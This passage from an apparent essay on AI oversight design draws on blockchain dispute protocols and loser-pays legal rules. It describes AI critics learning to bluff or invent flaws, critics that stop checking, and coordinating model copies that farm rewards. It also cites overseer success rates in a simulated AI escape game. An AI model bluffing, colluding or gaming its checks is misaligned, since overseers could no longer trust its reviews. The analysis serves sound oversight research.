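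Elo points measure ability on a scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each gap in ability smaller but adds another point where the chain can fail.

Suppose the target model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, but the task favours overseers enough to give a single step even odds. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, so two is the best number. If the task favours neither side at equal general ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case. Where overseers have a very large advantage, the best number approaches one step for every 174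 points of the gap.

To see how real tasks compare, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games as overseers and opponents. With a gap of 400 points, they estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The debate figure is little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on one set of questions, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In the malicious-code game, which is closest to the pull-request example, stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors, mostly because more of their malicious code worked rather than because they hid it better.

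The experiments tested one step at a time, and the calculation multiplies the results as if the steps were independent. Researchers also instructed the models to act as opponents, so the percentages are a rough guide to how oversight might fail in practice. The structure of the calculation still matters for appeals because a later level of appeal can correct an earlier mistake, while one failure in a chain of overseers leaves an untrustworthy model in control of every later step.

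A protocol that sends each appeal to a stronger judge depends on both processes. In the two-step example, the strongest judge would have only a 58% chance of having passed proper oversight. Replacing it with a panel of 31 copies would not change that, because every copy would have whatever fault the overseers missed.

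## Deposits that grow with each challenge

In Kleros and Accord, each appeal costs more than the last because the panel is larger. Other systems require a larger deposit for each new challenge, even before any judge has looked at the dispute. Their designers expect liars to give up sooner than people who know they are right.

### Doubling ten times

Suppose Alice deposits 1 unit on the right answer to a question on Reality.eth, Bob deposits 2 units to replace it with a wrong answer, and they continue until the deposit has doubled ten times.

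| Doublings | New deposit | Alice's total at risk | Bob's total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (Alice) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 (Bob) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 (Alice) | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 (Bob) | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 (Alice) | 21 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 (Bob) | 21 | 42 |
| 6 | 64 (Alice) | 85 | 42 |
| 7 | 128 (Bob) | 85 | 170 |
| 8 | 256 (Alice) | 341 | 170 |
| 9 | 512 (Bob) | 341 | 682 |
| 10 | 1,024 (Alice) | 1,365 | 682 |

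If the clock then runs out, Alice gets back her 1,365 and takes Bob's 682.

Each new deposit is one unit more than everything already on the table. Before the ninth doubling, Alice has 341 at risk and Bob has 170, for a total of 511. If Bob stops there, he loses his 170. Depositing 512 leaves him 511 better off than stopping if he wins, and 512 worse off if he loses. He should therefore continue only if he is more likely than not to win.

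If either side can pay to bring in an arbitrator that is right 90% of the time, each further deposit on the lie loses about 80% of its value on average, and each further deposit on the truth gains about 80%. Alice therefore has a reason to answer Bob at every stage, and since Bob can work this out, he does best not to start. Doubling also postpones arbitration until enough money is at stake to justify the fee. For example, a fee of 100 is worth paying when 255 units are at stake, but not when only 31 are.

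This reasoning leaves out whatever Bob could gain outside the game. If the false answer would release an insurance payout of 10,000, a 10% chance of fooling the arbitrator is worth more than the 512 he would have to deposit. His first lie costs him only 2 units, so it is worthwhile if the chance that nobody will correct it in time is more than about 1 in 5,000.

Alice can also run out of money. If she starts with 300 units, she has 215 left after the sixth doubling and can't answer Bob's 128 with 256. A richer liar can always win this way against a lone opponent, but Bob doesn't need to be richer. The rules let him deposit more than double, so he could answer Alice's first unit with 150, and she would need 300 to reply but have only 299 left.

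Someone who has the right answer but can't match the next deposit is protected if somebody else can step in or if she can afford the arbitrator. In Reality.eth's own example, Alice deposits 5 units on the right answer, and a newcomer, Charlie, later takes it over with a deposit of 80. Charlie wins and must pay Alice a takeover fee of 4. Alice, who found the answer, makes a profit of 6, while Charlie, who had the money to defend it, makes 136, including the asker's bounty of 100.

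### When the token holders decide

Augur, a platform where people bet on future events, has no outside arbitrator. As its white paper, *Augur* (2015), explains, people who own a token called REP deposit it on the outcome they say happened. If *A* is the total already deposited and *S* is the part on the challenger's outcome, the challenger must add

2*A* − 3*S*.

In Augur, if the first report is backed by a deposit of 1 unit, successive challenges require deposits of 2, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. Each challenge brings the total staked on its outcome to twice the total staked on all the others. Augur destroys 20% of the losing deposits and gives the rest to the winners, so a winning deposit earns a 40% profit. A newcomer should join only if they have at least a 71% chance of being right.

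Many people can contribute to one deposit. Once a challenge reaches 0.02% of all REP, the next one has to wait for a new weekly window, which gives people time to contribute. Six or seven doublings later, when a challenge reaches 2.5%, REP splits into a separate version for each outcome. Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens to one of them, and the version that attracts the most tokens decides the dispute. Augur's designers expect holders to choose the true outcome because nobody would bet on a platform that settles bets wrongly, so the false version's tokens would be worthless.

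In 2026 Augur's supporters tested this in public. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest of deposits between REP holders and an attacker, and a later notice on the same site announced that the split had begun. This is evidence that the mechanism can run as far as a split, but it is weaker evidence about a real attack because the holders had months of warning.

### A judge that checks one step

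Optimism, a rival of Arbitrum, also uses deposits in disputes about computations. In both systems, a result becomes final after about a week unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one step, which a program on Ethereum checks.

Unlike Reality.eth's arbitrator, that program doesn't make mistakes, so an honest participant who can keep going will always win. An attacker can only try to make the honest side run out of money, which *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) calls a resource exhaustion attack, or make everyone wait, which it calls a delay attack. Flooding, which means opening many false disputes at once, can do both.

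Arbitrum's first protocol was vulnerable to delay because it let each participant take part in only one dispute at a time. An attacker could open ten accounts, using one to back a false result and nine to back the true one. One after another, the nine would challenge the first and deliberately lose, as slowly as the rules allowed. With *N* accounts this would take about 2*N* challenge periods, or 20 weeks for ten accounts. Arbitrum therefore restricted the protocol to a group of known participants. Letting all disputes run at once would have removed the delay, but every honest participant would have had to fight every dishonest one.

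BoLD, which replaced it, closes this gap by making participants use a single hash to commit to every intermediate state of the computation as well as the result. Anyone who commits to the true history cannot misrepresent it later, so nobody can lose on purpose while defending the truth. Honest participants need only one deposit between them, and any of them can make the next move without trusting the others.

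### What to do about a flood

BoLD deals with all false claims at the same time. Each claim has a timer that runs while nobody disputes it, and the honest side has to challenge each false claim before its timer reaches a threshold. All disputes end within two challenge periods, however many claims there are, but the honest side's costs rise in proportion to the number of claims. Arbitrum adopted BoLD in February 2025, when it held about $10 billion that a successful attacker might have stolen, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

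Optimism's dispute game also runs in parallel. It requires a small deposit with every move, including each narrowing step, so an attacker can start cheaply, but the honest side must match the attacker's deposits throughout.

Cartesi, another network, matches false claims against one another. Its first protocol, PRT, is a knockout tournament. With 1,000 false claims, the true one has to win about ten matches, but an attacker can stretch each round to a week or more. This is because each player gets a week on the clock to protect against censorship. With less time, somebody who could keep an honest player's moves off Ethereum for a few days would win by default.

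*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) shortens the rounds by letting claims lose more than once. Each claim starts with 21 lives, gets about ten hours per match and loses a life each time it runs out of time. Someone who can censor for a week in total can take at most 20 of the true claim's 21 lives. Dave also pairs claims with similar numbers of lives left, so that the false ones eliminate one another faster.

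*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which one honest claim faces many dishonest challengers. The honest side starts with a few disputes and uses its winnings to pay the deposits for the next round, which typically has twice as many. If it starts with one dispute, it can handle 1,023 challengers in ten rounds without adding money of its own. The protocol fixes this schedule in advance because Bitcoin's simple scripts can't adjust it to earlier results.

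### An attack that costs a million ether

*The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a paper by Dave's designers, includes a comparison with a hypothetical attacker willing to lose a million ether, Ethereum's currency. At the April 2025 price of about $2,000 per ether, that is about $2 billion.

| Protocol | Deposit (ether) | Honest side's expense (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week |
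| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week |
| PRT | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks |

The honest side gets its expenses back after it wins, so the third column shows how much money it must have available until then. In BATTLE, which isn't in the comparison, the honest side's deposit stays constant and the number of rounds grows as it does in a tournament.

The comparison favours Dave in several ways. A million ether buys about 333,000 false claims at 3 ether each, and by the designers' figures, that many would cause a delay of about 34 days. The three weeks in the table fit a faster variant that the designers had left for future work. Dave's costs are also estimates, because the designers had no complete implementation. For Optimism, Nehab and colleagues put the honest side's expense at 51% of the attacker's, about half the figure in the table.

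The choice of BoLD version matters more. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, replied that the comparison used a version that settles disputes in several stages, with deposits at each, while Dave relies on newer cryptographic proofs to do it in one. BoLD could use those proofs too. If the attacker has *T* to spend, each claim needs a deposit of *B* and the honest side pays *P* to defeat one false claim, the honest side needs at most

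*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

A larger deposit means fewer false claims, but the honest side also has to put down more money. The total the honest side needs is lowest when the deposit *B* is the square root of *T* × *P*. Shoup estimates *P* at 1.3 ether, so against an attacker with a million ether, the best deposit is about 1,140 ether and the honest side needs about 2,280. That is far less than 150,000 but far more than Dave's 7.

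Shoup also describes deposits that grow with the number of claims: *P* for the first, 2*P* for the second and 3*P* for the third. If *P* is 1 and an attacker makes 100 false claims, the attacker deposits 5,050 in total. An honest participant who makes the next claim deposits 101 and pays 100 to defeat the false ones. In the worst case, this scheme costs the honest side about 40% more than the best fixed deposit, but nobody has to guess the attacker's budget, and deposits stay small when there is no attack.

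### Small deposits, large deposits and waiting

If the deposit is small, an attacker can open many disputes. The honest side may run out of money if the protocol handles them in parallel, and everyone waits if it handles them one after another. A large deposit limits the number of disputes but excludes honest challengers who can't afford it. BoLD's deposit is 3,600 ether, or about $7 million. Participants can pool their money, which helps if enough of them notice the false claim and act within the week.

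Nehab and colleagues accept some delay because an attacker in Dave can only make people wait, whereas one who outspends the honest side in BoLD could take everything. That seems reasonable where a wrong result would be a disaster. But delay is harmful too, and an attacker could cause it cheaply. Shoup calculates that one false claim, with a deposit of 3 ether, could add 1.75 days to a dispute in Dave's faster variant.

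The deposit needed to discourage this depends on how much ether users are waiting to withdraw. Shoup first assumed that all users would try to withdraw at once. At 5% interest, delaying a million ether for 1.75 days would cost them about 240 ether. When a reader asked about ordinary days, Shoup put the cost at only 1.4 ether, less than the deposit Dave's designers suggest. Users had made two withdrawals of 100,000 ether in the previous 90 days, and delaying one of that size would cost about 24 ether. A deposit set for the worst day will therefore be far too high for honest participants on most other days.

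### Who watches when nobody cheats

All these protocols assume that at least one honest participant is checking. Alvarez and colleagues point out that if nobody cheats, there are no forfeited deposits, so honest watchers have to be paid from another source. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) adds that when cheating looks unlikely, participants spend the least by assuming that someone else has checked.

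Suppose a check costs 1 unit and catching a false claim earns 1,000. Checking is profitable only if more than one claim in 1,000 is false. If ten watchers check every claim, and only the first to catch a false one earns the reward, each has a one in ten chance of earning it, so the threshold rises to one in 100. Good watching discourages cheating, but when there are too few false claims to catch, watchers stop checking and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Raising the reward lowers the rate of cheating at which people stop checking, but never to zero.

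The reward may not even reach an honest watcher. *Hollow Victory* (2025) argues that a challenger can win a dispute without making a proper profit, and that a dishonest proposer can exploit the way these systems reward challengers. Suppose a cheat forfeits 100, of which 80 goes to the first successful challenger. The cheat could also run a challenger and file first whenever somebody else seems about to object. A failed attempt would then cost the cheat only 20, and the person who did the checking would earn nothing. Augur destroys part of each forfeited deposit, which at least guarantees that a cheat who challenges itself loses something.

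One alternative is to pay people for showing up. Augur shares its fees with REP holders who buy a "participation token" during the week, even if there was nothing to report. But a holder can buy one without checking any outcome, and the payments evidently didn't keep everyone alert. The Defiant's *REP jumps 50 in a week as dev gets community support* reports that Micah Zoltu, who organised the 2026 test, wanted to reduce the holders to those "who are actually paying attention". Arbitrum's nodes instead check results by default, and watching requires no deposit, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes*.

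An attacker can also exhaust people's attention. Reality.eth's white paper warns that someone could make one wrong answer hard to find by posting a flood of other questions and answering them correctly, recovering almost all the money. Its remedy is a nonrefundable fee for each question.

### When the deposit is reward or computing time

An AI debater doesn't carry reward from one debate to the next, so it can't be rich in the way Bob can. But the problem returns if a developer gives each side a fixed budget of points. If the coder and the critic each have 100 points and the highest unanswered deposit wins, whichever side first deposits 51 wins without an argument, because the other would have to double that to 102. A deposit should therefore entitle a side to a hearing but never settle the question by itself.

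Doubling the deposits also causes problems in training. If the tenth doubling puts 1,024 points at stake, a few long disputes will dominate what the model learns. If the developer scales the deposits so that the last is 1 point, the first is about a thousandth of a point, and losing it will have little effect on training. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem with its rising stakes. Shoup's use of growing deposits may be better, with the deposit rising with the number of claims one side has open.

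A coder can make a critic run out of computing time, for example by making 1,000 doubtful claims about a pull request when the critic has time to run only 100 tests. The developer can guard against this as Arbitrum does, by making the coder commit to its full account before the critic objects and by letting several critics build on one another's work.

The blockchain protocols depend on a final check that never fails, but an AI judge sometimes will. If the judge is right 95% of the time, a true claim survives ten matches in a knockout tournament only 60% of the time. If it has to beat 100 false claims one by one, it survives less than 1% of the time, so an attacker can win by flooding the protocol with false claims, not just delay the result. Giving each claim extra lives, as Dave does, could partly fix this. If a claim is eliminated only after a second loss, the true one survives ten matches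 91% of the time, though the false ones also get more hearings.

A critic can also stop checking the coder's work. If each check reduces the critic's reward and the coder rarely makes mistakes, the critic will earn more by approving everything without reading it. The developer can compensate the critic for the reward it loses by checking, or plant known flaws in some pull requests so that checking always has a chance of earning reward. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, or the critic will learn to find only the planted ones.

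Rewards for finding flaws also need a limit. If the critic gains 10 points for each flaw and the coder loses 5, two copies of one model that coordinate can together gain 5 points every time the coder plants a flaw for the critic to find. Giving the critic fewer points than the coder loses removes that gain.

Shoup also suggests a way to cap the honest side's costs in a flood of false claims. Once about ten are open, proving the whole computation correct becomes cheaper than continuing to answer them, so the honest side needs less than 2 ether in total, however many more arrive. In code review, the equivalent would be to stop the debate once a set number of challenges are open and have an engineer read the entire pull request, which works only if the pull request is short enough for somebody to read.

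## Making the loser pay

A challenger who posts a deposit knows in advance what a failed challenge will cost. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' legal costs, so the cost of losing also depends on what the opponent spends. That changes who brings a challenge, how hard each side fights and whether they settle.

### When a challenge is worth bringing

Suppose 100 is at stake, each side would spend 10, and the challenger cares only about the average result. Under the American rule, the challenger pays 10 win or lose, so a challenge with a probability *p* of success is worth 100*p* − 10. This is positive if *p* is above 10%. Under the English rule, the challenger pays nothing after a win and 20 after a loss, so the challenge is worth 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*). This is positive if *p* is above 16.7%.

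| Chance of winning | Worth under the American rule | Worth under the English rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −8 |
| 15% | 5 | −2 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 70 | 76 |

The English rule makes a challenge less attractive when the challenger's chance of winning is below 50% and more attractive when it is above 50%. *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998) gives the general formulas for the minimum chance of winning that makes a challenge worthwhile, which are *c*/*A* under the American rule and 2*c*/(*A* + 2*c*) under the English rule, where *A* is the amount at stake and *c* is each side's cost.

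When the stakes are small, the English rule has the lower threshold. With only 15 at stake, a challenger needs a 67% chance of winning under the American rule and 57% under the English rule. Katz gives the example of a faulty ballpoint pen, which no buyer would sue over unless the losing seller also had to pay the legal costs. The English rule therefore encourages strong claims over small sums, which are expensive to hear relative to the amount at stake, and discourages weak claims over large sums.

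The English rule also makes the right cost for an appeal easier to find. In the earlier example of an appeals judge who reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones, an appeal had to cost between 20 and 80 to attract only losers who should have won. If the loser pays for both sides, each side's cost can be anywhere from 12.5 to 200.

### Why each dispute can cost more

These sums assume each side spends 10, but Katz explains that fee shifting gives both sides reasons to spend more. The legal costs become part of what the parties are fighting over, and each side discounts its own spending by its chance of getting the money back. If both agree that the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, an extra dollar of legal work costs the plaintiff 10 cents on average and the defendant 90 cents, so the rule helps the side that was already ahead.

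In an extreme case, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the plaintiff spends *x* and the defendant *y*, the plaintiff loses with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*) and then pays both sides' costs, *x* + *y*. Her average bill is *y*, whatever she spends. More spending raises her chance of winning and costs her nothing on average, and the same is true for the defendant, so neither side has a reason to stop. At the other extreme, if spending can't affect the result, the English rule doesn't change how much each side spends. Katz estimated from survey data on real lawsuits that switching from the American to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%.

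Courts limit this by making the loser pay only reasonable costs. A debate protocol that charged the loser for both sides' computing time would need a similar limit.

However, making the loser pay may reduce the spending that one side forces on the other. In American lawsuits, a party can cheaply send its opponent a long list of questions and document requests that are expensive to answer. Under the English rule, that party risks paying for the answers if it loses. Similarly, a critic can write one line that forces the coder to trace an entire function.

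Fee shifting can also prevent settlements. Suppose the plaintiff thinks she has a 60% chance of winning 100, the defendant puts her chance at 42%, and a trial costs each side 10. Under the American rule, she will accept 50 or more and he will pay up to 52, so they can settle. Under the English rule, the loser pays the full 20 in costs. She thinks she has only a 40% chance of paying it, so she wants at least 52, while he will pay no more than 50.4. They can't settle because each side's optimism applies to the legal costs as well as the 100. But the English rule also makes a trial riskier and more expensive, which encourages settlement. Katz concludes that theory can't determine which effect is larger.

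### Weak claims and poor claimants

In the first example, the possible results are a gain of 90 or a loss of 10 under the American rule, and a gain of 100 or a loss of 20 under the English rule. The English rule's wider spread matters more to people with little money. Suppose, for example, that people value doubling their wealth equally, however much they start with.

| Challenger's savings | Chance needed, American rule | Chance needed, English rule |
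|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 17% |
| 25 | 25% | 50% |

A person with savings of 25 and a 40% chance of winning would go ahead under the American rule but not under the English rule. Someone with savings of 1,000 and the same claim would go ahead under both. The English rule deters the first person because they have less money. Counting abandoned claims doesn't show whether the rule deterred weak claims or poor claimants.

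A claimant with no savings may be harder to deter, because the winner can't collect the costs. Insurers and lawyers who charge only if they win can take on part of the risk. Gryphon (2008), writing for the Manhattan Institute think tank, argued for bringing a loser-pays rule to America, but with insurance for claimants and a cap on the fees a winner could recover.

Making the loser pay can sometimes encourage weak claims. Katz points out that a lawsuit proceeds in stages, and a plaintiff who can drop it before trial without penalty has something like a financial option. She can sue and then continue only if the evidence develops well. Options are worth more when the possible results are more spread out, and the English rule increases that spread, so it can make a long shot worth starting. A debate protocol that let critics withdraw without penalty just before the verdict would create the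 same incentive.

### Florida's experiment

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. The state medical association had supported the law, but its supporters backed repeal after several expensive and well-publicised verdicts against doctors.

Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, compared claims under the two rules using insurance records of about 8,000 Florida claims from 1985 to 1988, two-thirds of them under the English rule, and a second set of claims from 1975 to 1978. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, studied the Florida records again over a longer period. The table converts both pairs' results, including figures from a 1990 paper by Snyder and Hughes, into outcomes per 1,000 claims.

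| Outcome | Hughes and Snyder: English | Hughes and Snyder: American | Helland and Yoon: English | Helland and Yoon: American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped without payment | 539 | 435 | 329 | 357 |
| Settled | 404 | 458 | 498 | 511 |
| Decided by a court | 57 | 107 | 173 | 132 |
| Share of trials the plaintiff won | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

In Hughes and Snyder's figures, plaintiffs won about 12 trials per 1,000 claims with or without the loser-pays rule, and lost about 45 with it, compared with 95 without it. This is what we would expect if the rule deterred mainly weak claims. But claimants also dropped 104 more claims per 1,000 under the rule, which corresponds to 50 fewer trials and 54 fewer settlements, so some of the people who gave up might otherwise have received money.

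The average award to plaintiffs who won rose from about $216,000 to $321,000 in 1980 dollars. Hughes and Snyder concluded that the quality of the surviving claims must have improved. According to Katz, they also accepted that higher legal costs might instead have driven away people with small claims, whether or not the claims were good. Defendants spent more per case, and total spending on litigation rose even though fewer cases went to trial.

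Helland and Yoon found the opposite on drops and trials. They counted only claims filed in court, and left out those where the injury happened under one rule and the filing under another. When they used Hughes and Snyder's period and included unfiled claims, they still found fewer drops under the English rule (50%, against 58%). They suggest that different definitions of a trial and changes over time may explain why the settlement rates differ. The Florida records therefore don't firmly establish that the rule made more people drop their claims. Both pairs found that plaintiffs won a larger share of trials under the rule.

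The English rule can raise awards by changing which cases go to trial, even if it doesn't change the result of any individual case. To account for this, Helland and Yoon calculated upper and lower bounds for awards under the English rule. They assumed that any dispute that would settle under the English rule would also settle under the American rule, which implies that about 20% of the English-rule trials would not have happened under the American rule. They couldn't identify those trials, so they removed the largest 20% of awards and then, separately, the smallest 20%. Even without the largest awards, the median was about $335,000 in 2011 dollars, compared with $225,000 under the American rule. The average award could have moved in either direction.

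They trimmed the American-rule cases in the same way to compare settlements. The average settlement was $321,000 under the English rule and at most $268,000 in comparable cases under the American rule. This result did not hold when they allowed the rule to affect which claims people dropped.

Larger settlements don't prove that the claims were better, either. Suppose a plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning 100, both sides know it, and a trial would cost each of them 10. If they settle midway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay, the settlement is 80 under the American rule and 86 under the English rule. The same claim settles for more under the English rule because the defendant would probably have to pay the plaintiff's costs after a trial.

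### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the strength of each claim, which avoids the selection problem. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees*, Coughlan and Plott had participants choose how much to spend on disputes whose outcomes depended partly on spending and partly on merit. The English rule led to significantly higher spending at trial and significantly fewer trials, but average spending per dispute was still higher.

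Experiments on whether making the loser pay encourages settlement give different results depending on their design. Coursey and Stanley found in 1988 that pairs of students settled more often under the English rule, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs. Katz notes that everyone in their experiment was told the odds, which ruled out the optimism that might prevent a settlement. In McCabe and Inglis (2007), *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform*, the rule had no significant effect on settlement. In 46% of the cases that went to court, both sides had turned down offers better than the result they could expect there.

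How lawyers charge may matter as much as who pays the costs. Gabuthy, Peterle and Tisserand (2021), in *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation*, assigned 192 participants to be plaintiffs or lawyers. Plaintiffs saw the damage they had suffered and the merit of their case, then decided whether to hire a lawyer and sue. Under both the American and English rules, plaintiffs brought 30.6% of zero-merit cases when lawyers charged a flat fee. When lawyers took a share of the winnings, plaintiffs brought 37.5% under the American rule and 59.7% under the English rule.

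A case with zero merit still had an 8% to 33% chance of succeeding, depending on the lawyer's effort. Lawyers worked hardest when they took a share and the loser paid, and plaintiffs may have expected this. But at the average share that hired lawyers charged, a zero-merit case lost the plaintiff money on average, even with the largest damage and the greatest effort. The threshold formula predicts what plaintiffs would do if they calculated carefully, and many of these plaintiffs evidently didn't. In their earlier paper on the flat-fee sessions, *English versus American rule*, Gabuthy, Peterle and Tisserand (2020) concluded that the English rule helps screen out low-quality claims, so its benefit may come from discouraging weak cases that have some merit.

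*Spite in Litigation* (2023) reports that people willing to pay to make an opponent worse off spent more on litigation and asked for larger settlements. More spiteful groups also had lower expected payoffs, especially in cases with little merit under the English (loser-pays) rule. Two AI debaters that split a fixed reward have a similar incentive.

### Capping the loser's bill

England made the opposite change by weakening a loser-pays rule. In October 2010, one of the two courts that hear intellectual property cases in England and Wales capped the costs a winner could recover at £50,000 for a trial on liability, while the other, the High Court, kept the old rule. Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, compared the two courts using more than 2,000 paper case files from 2007 to 2013.

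After the cap, patent filings in the first court rose by about 65% relative to the High Court. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for this increase, but when the researchers compared patent cases with other cases in the same court, large firms accounted for the increase. Small plaintiffs also won less often at trial after the cap, and large plaintiffs hired smaller law firms, which suggests the large ones spent less. The sample is small, with only 89 patent cases in the capped court over seven years. The court also introduced other reforms around the same time, though Helmers and colleagues give reasons to think these had little effect on the cases they studied.

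The lower win rate doesn't prove that the old rule had been keeping out bad claims, because the person with savings of 25 and a 40% chance of winning would also return after a cap, and would lower the average if most existing claimants had better odds. A claim with a 40% chance may well deserve a hearing. To separate the effect of a weak claim from the effect of having little money, a researcher would have to compare rich and poor claimants whose claims were equally strong. An AI developer can do this more easily than a court by planting known flaws.

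### A price for failed challenges

An AI critic faces a simpler version of the same choice. Suppose a successful challenge pays 1, conceding pays 0 and a failed challenge costs *k*. A challenge with probability *p* of success is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so the critic should make it only if *p* is above

*k*/(1 + *k*).

The threshold is 20% if *k* is 1/4 and 50% if *k* is 1. Under the English rule, *k* = 2*c*/*A*. In the example with 100 at stake, *k* is 0.2, which gives the same threshold of 16.7%.

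If there is no penalty for failing, a challenge is worth *p*, which is never below zero. Bluffing is then never worse than conceding, and it is better whenever the judge might fall for it. Instructing critics to be honest doesn't change this calculation, so it isn't surprising that critics trained without a penalty learned to bluff.

With a reliable judge, a developer can choose *k* by weighing missed flaws against wasted hearings. If catching one flaw in a pull request is worth 20 wasted hearings, the critic should object whenever it has more than about a 5% chance of being right, which means setting *k* to only 1/20. A penalty of 1 would stop the critic from reporting a bug it rated 40% likely, and most developers would want to hear about that bug.

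### When the judge gets it wrong

The threshold applies to the critic's chance of winning, which can differ from its chance of being right. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones. A critic that knows the code is sound still wins 20% of the time, so *k* must be above 1/4 to make bluffing unprofitable, and the 1/20 that suited a reliable judge is too low. A critic that knows of a real flaw wins 80% of the time, so *k* must be below 4 or the critic will stay silent.

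No value of *k* can deter false accusations and still reward true objections if some real flaws are harder to explain than invented ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of objections about a subtle flaw and 40% of confident false accusations. With *k* at 1/2, a false accusation gains 0.1 on average and a true objection loses 0.05, so the critic would learn to invent flaws and keep quiet about subtle ones. Raising *k* doesn't help, because true objections lose on average once *k* passes about 0.43, while false ones still gain until *k* reaches 0.67. The developer has to improve the judge or give the critic a better way to prove its point, such as running the code.

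It also matters who receives the penalty. If the coder does, as the winner receives costs in England, the coder can profit by writing sound code that looks faulty to draw the critic's attack. Katz describes work on *decoupling*, in which the loser pays a different amount from what the winner receives. A developer can easily do this by deducting points from the critic without giving them to anyone.

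### Charging only bad faith

A narrower rule would charge a losing critic only if it had no good reason to object. American patent law shows how narrow such a rule can become. Courts may award legal fees to the winner in "exceptional cases". Before 2014, a winning defendant who relied on the weakness of the case had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the plaintiff had sued in bad faith and that the suit was objectively baseless (Cohen 2015). Helmers and colleagues report that fee awards became more common after the Supreme Court changed the test that year, but were still rare.

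Courts can look at how badly a party lost instead of trying to determine what the party was thinking. Katz reports a model by Bebchuk and Chang in which the loser pays only after a clear defeat. If well designed, such a rule can do better than either the English or the American rule at encouraging good claims and discouraging frivolous ones, because people who lose heavily are more likely to have known that their case was weak. Katz finds this more promising than general fee shifting, but calls the conclusion tentative. Both sides would also spend more to influence the margin of the result in cases close to the threshold for a clear defeat.

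The developer could measure the margin of a loss by collecting eight votes from the judge model, as Kenton and colleagues did. Suppose the developer charges the critic only if at most one vote is in the critic's favor. If the votes were independent, the critic would be charged about half the time for a bluff with a 20% chance of winning each vote, but less than 4% of the time for an honest objection with a 50% chance. The votes aren't independent in practice, so the real gap would be smaller. A critic that reports a subtle flaw could also lose 8–0 and be charged.

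The developer might instead ask the critic privately whether it believes its own objection, and penalize it for objecting when it answers no. During training, this would reward the critic for answering yes, so the developer would lose a useful source of information about what the critic believes, and the bluffing could continue. It would be safer to check a sample of objections against the facts, for instance by having an engineer run the code, and to penalize the critic only for false claims it could easily have tested.

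### Why a penalty in training isn't a bill

Making the loser of a lawsuit pay the winner's legal costs compensates the winner and may deter people who know about the rule in advance. A penalty in training only changes the model's future behaviour. It compensates nobody, since the developer has already paid for the computing time. So the argument that winners deserve full compensation, which Katz thinks explains much of the English rule's appeal, doesn't apply to training.

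A model has no savings to lose either. Training that maximises average reward gives a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 equal weight, so the critic won't avoid risk as a poor claimant does. But an inexperienced critic can still be deterred. If it wins 15% of its early challenges and *k* is 1/4, it loses about 0.06 per challenge on average and can learn to concede every time. It then makes no challenges from which it could learn to find flaws. The developer could start with a small *k* and raise it as the critic improves, or require some challenges regardless of their expected reward.

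The size of a penalty can also matter less than it seems. Some training methods rescale the rewards for several attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. If the critic challenges on every attempt, the only possible rewards are 1 and −*k*, and the rescaled rewards are the same whether *k* is 0 or 10. The critic still learns to prefer objections that win, but it doesn't learn to concede. The penalty favours conceding only when some of the compared attempts are concessions, so the developer may have to add some.

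After training ends, deducting points from the critic doesn't change its behaviour, just as the prospect of an appeal doesn't change a frozen judge's. If the critic is then used with a judge that is easier to fool, it will keep the habits it learned with the old one, even if bluffing would now succeed more often. If the developer continues training with the new judge, the same *k* may be too low to prevent bluffing.

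## Permission, filing fees and limits on challenges

Besides making the loser pay the winner's costs, a court can discourage weak challenges by requiring permission to appeal, charging a filing fee, or punishing people who file in bad faith. Some sports discourage them by limiting how many challenges a player can lose.

### A quick look before the full hearing

In the 2010 article, Shavell compares two ways to reach an appeals court. Under a right of appeal, the court hears every appeal in full. Under discretionary review, the court first looks briefly at the case and then decides whether to hear it in full.

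In the article's example, a full appeal costs $100,000 for both sides and the court combined. A brief screening costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The court learns from the screening whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%, and it hears a full appeal only if the chance is 90%.

Suppose a loser starts with a 50% chance of reversal. A direct appeal is worth $125,000 on average and costs $100,000, for a net gain of $25,000. With screening, half of the cases go to a full appeal, and each of those appeals is worth $225,000 and costs $100,000. The average gain across all screened cases is therefore $62,500, or $42,500 after subtracting the $20,000 cost of screening.

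| Chance of reversal | Net value of screening first | Net value of a direct appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 |
| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 |

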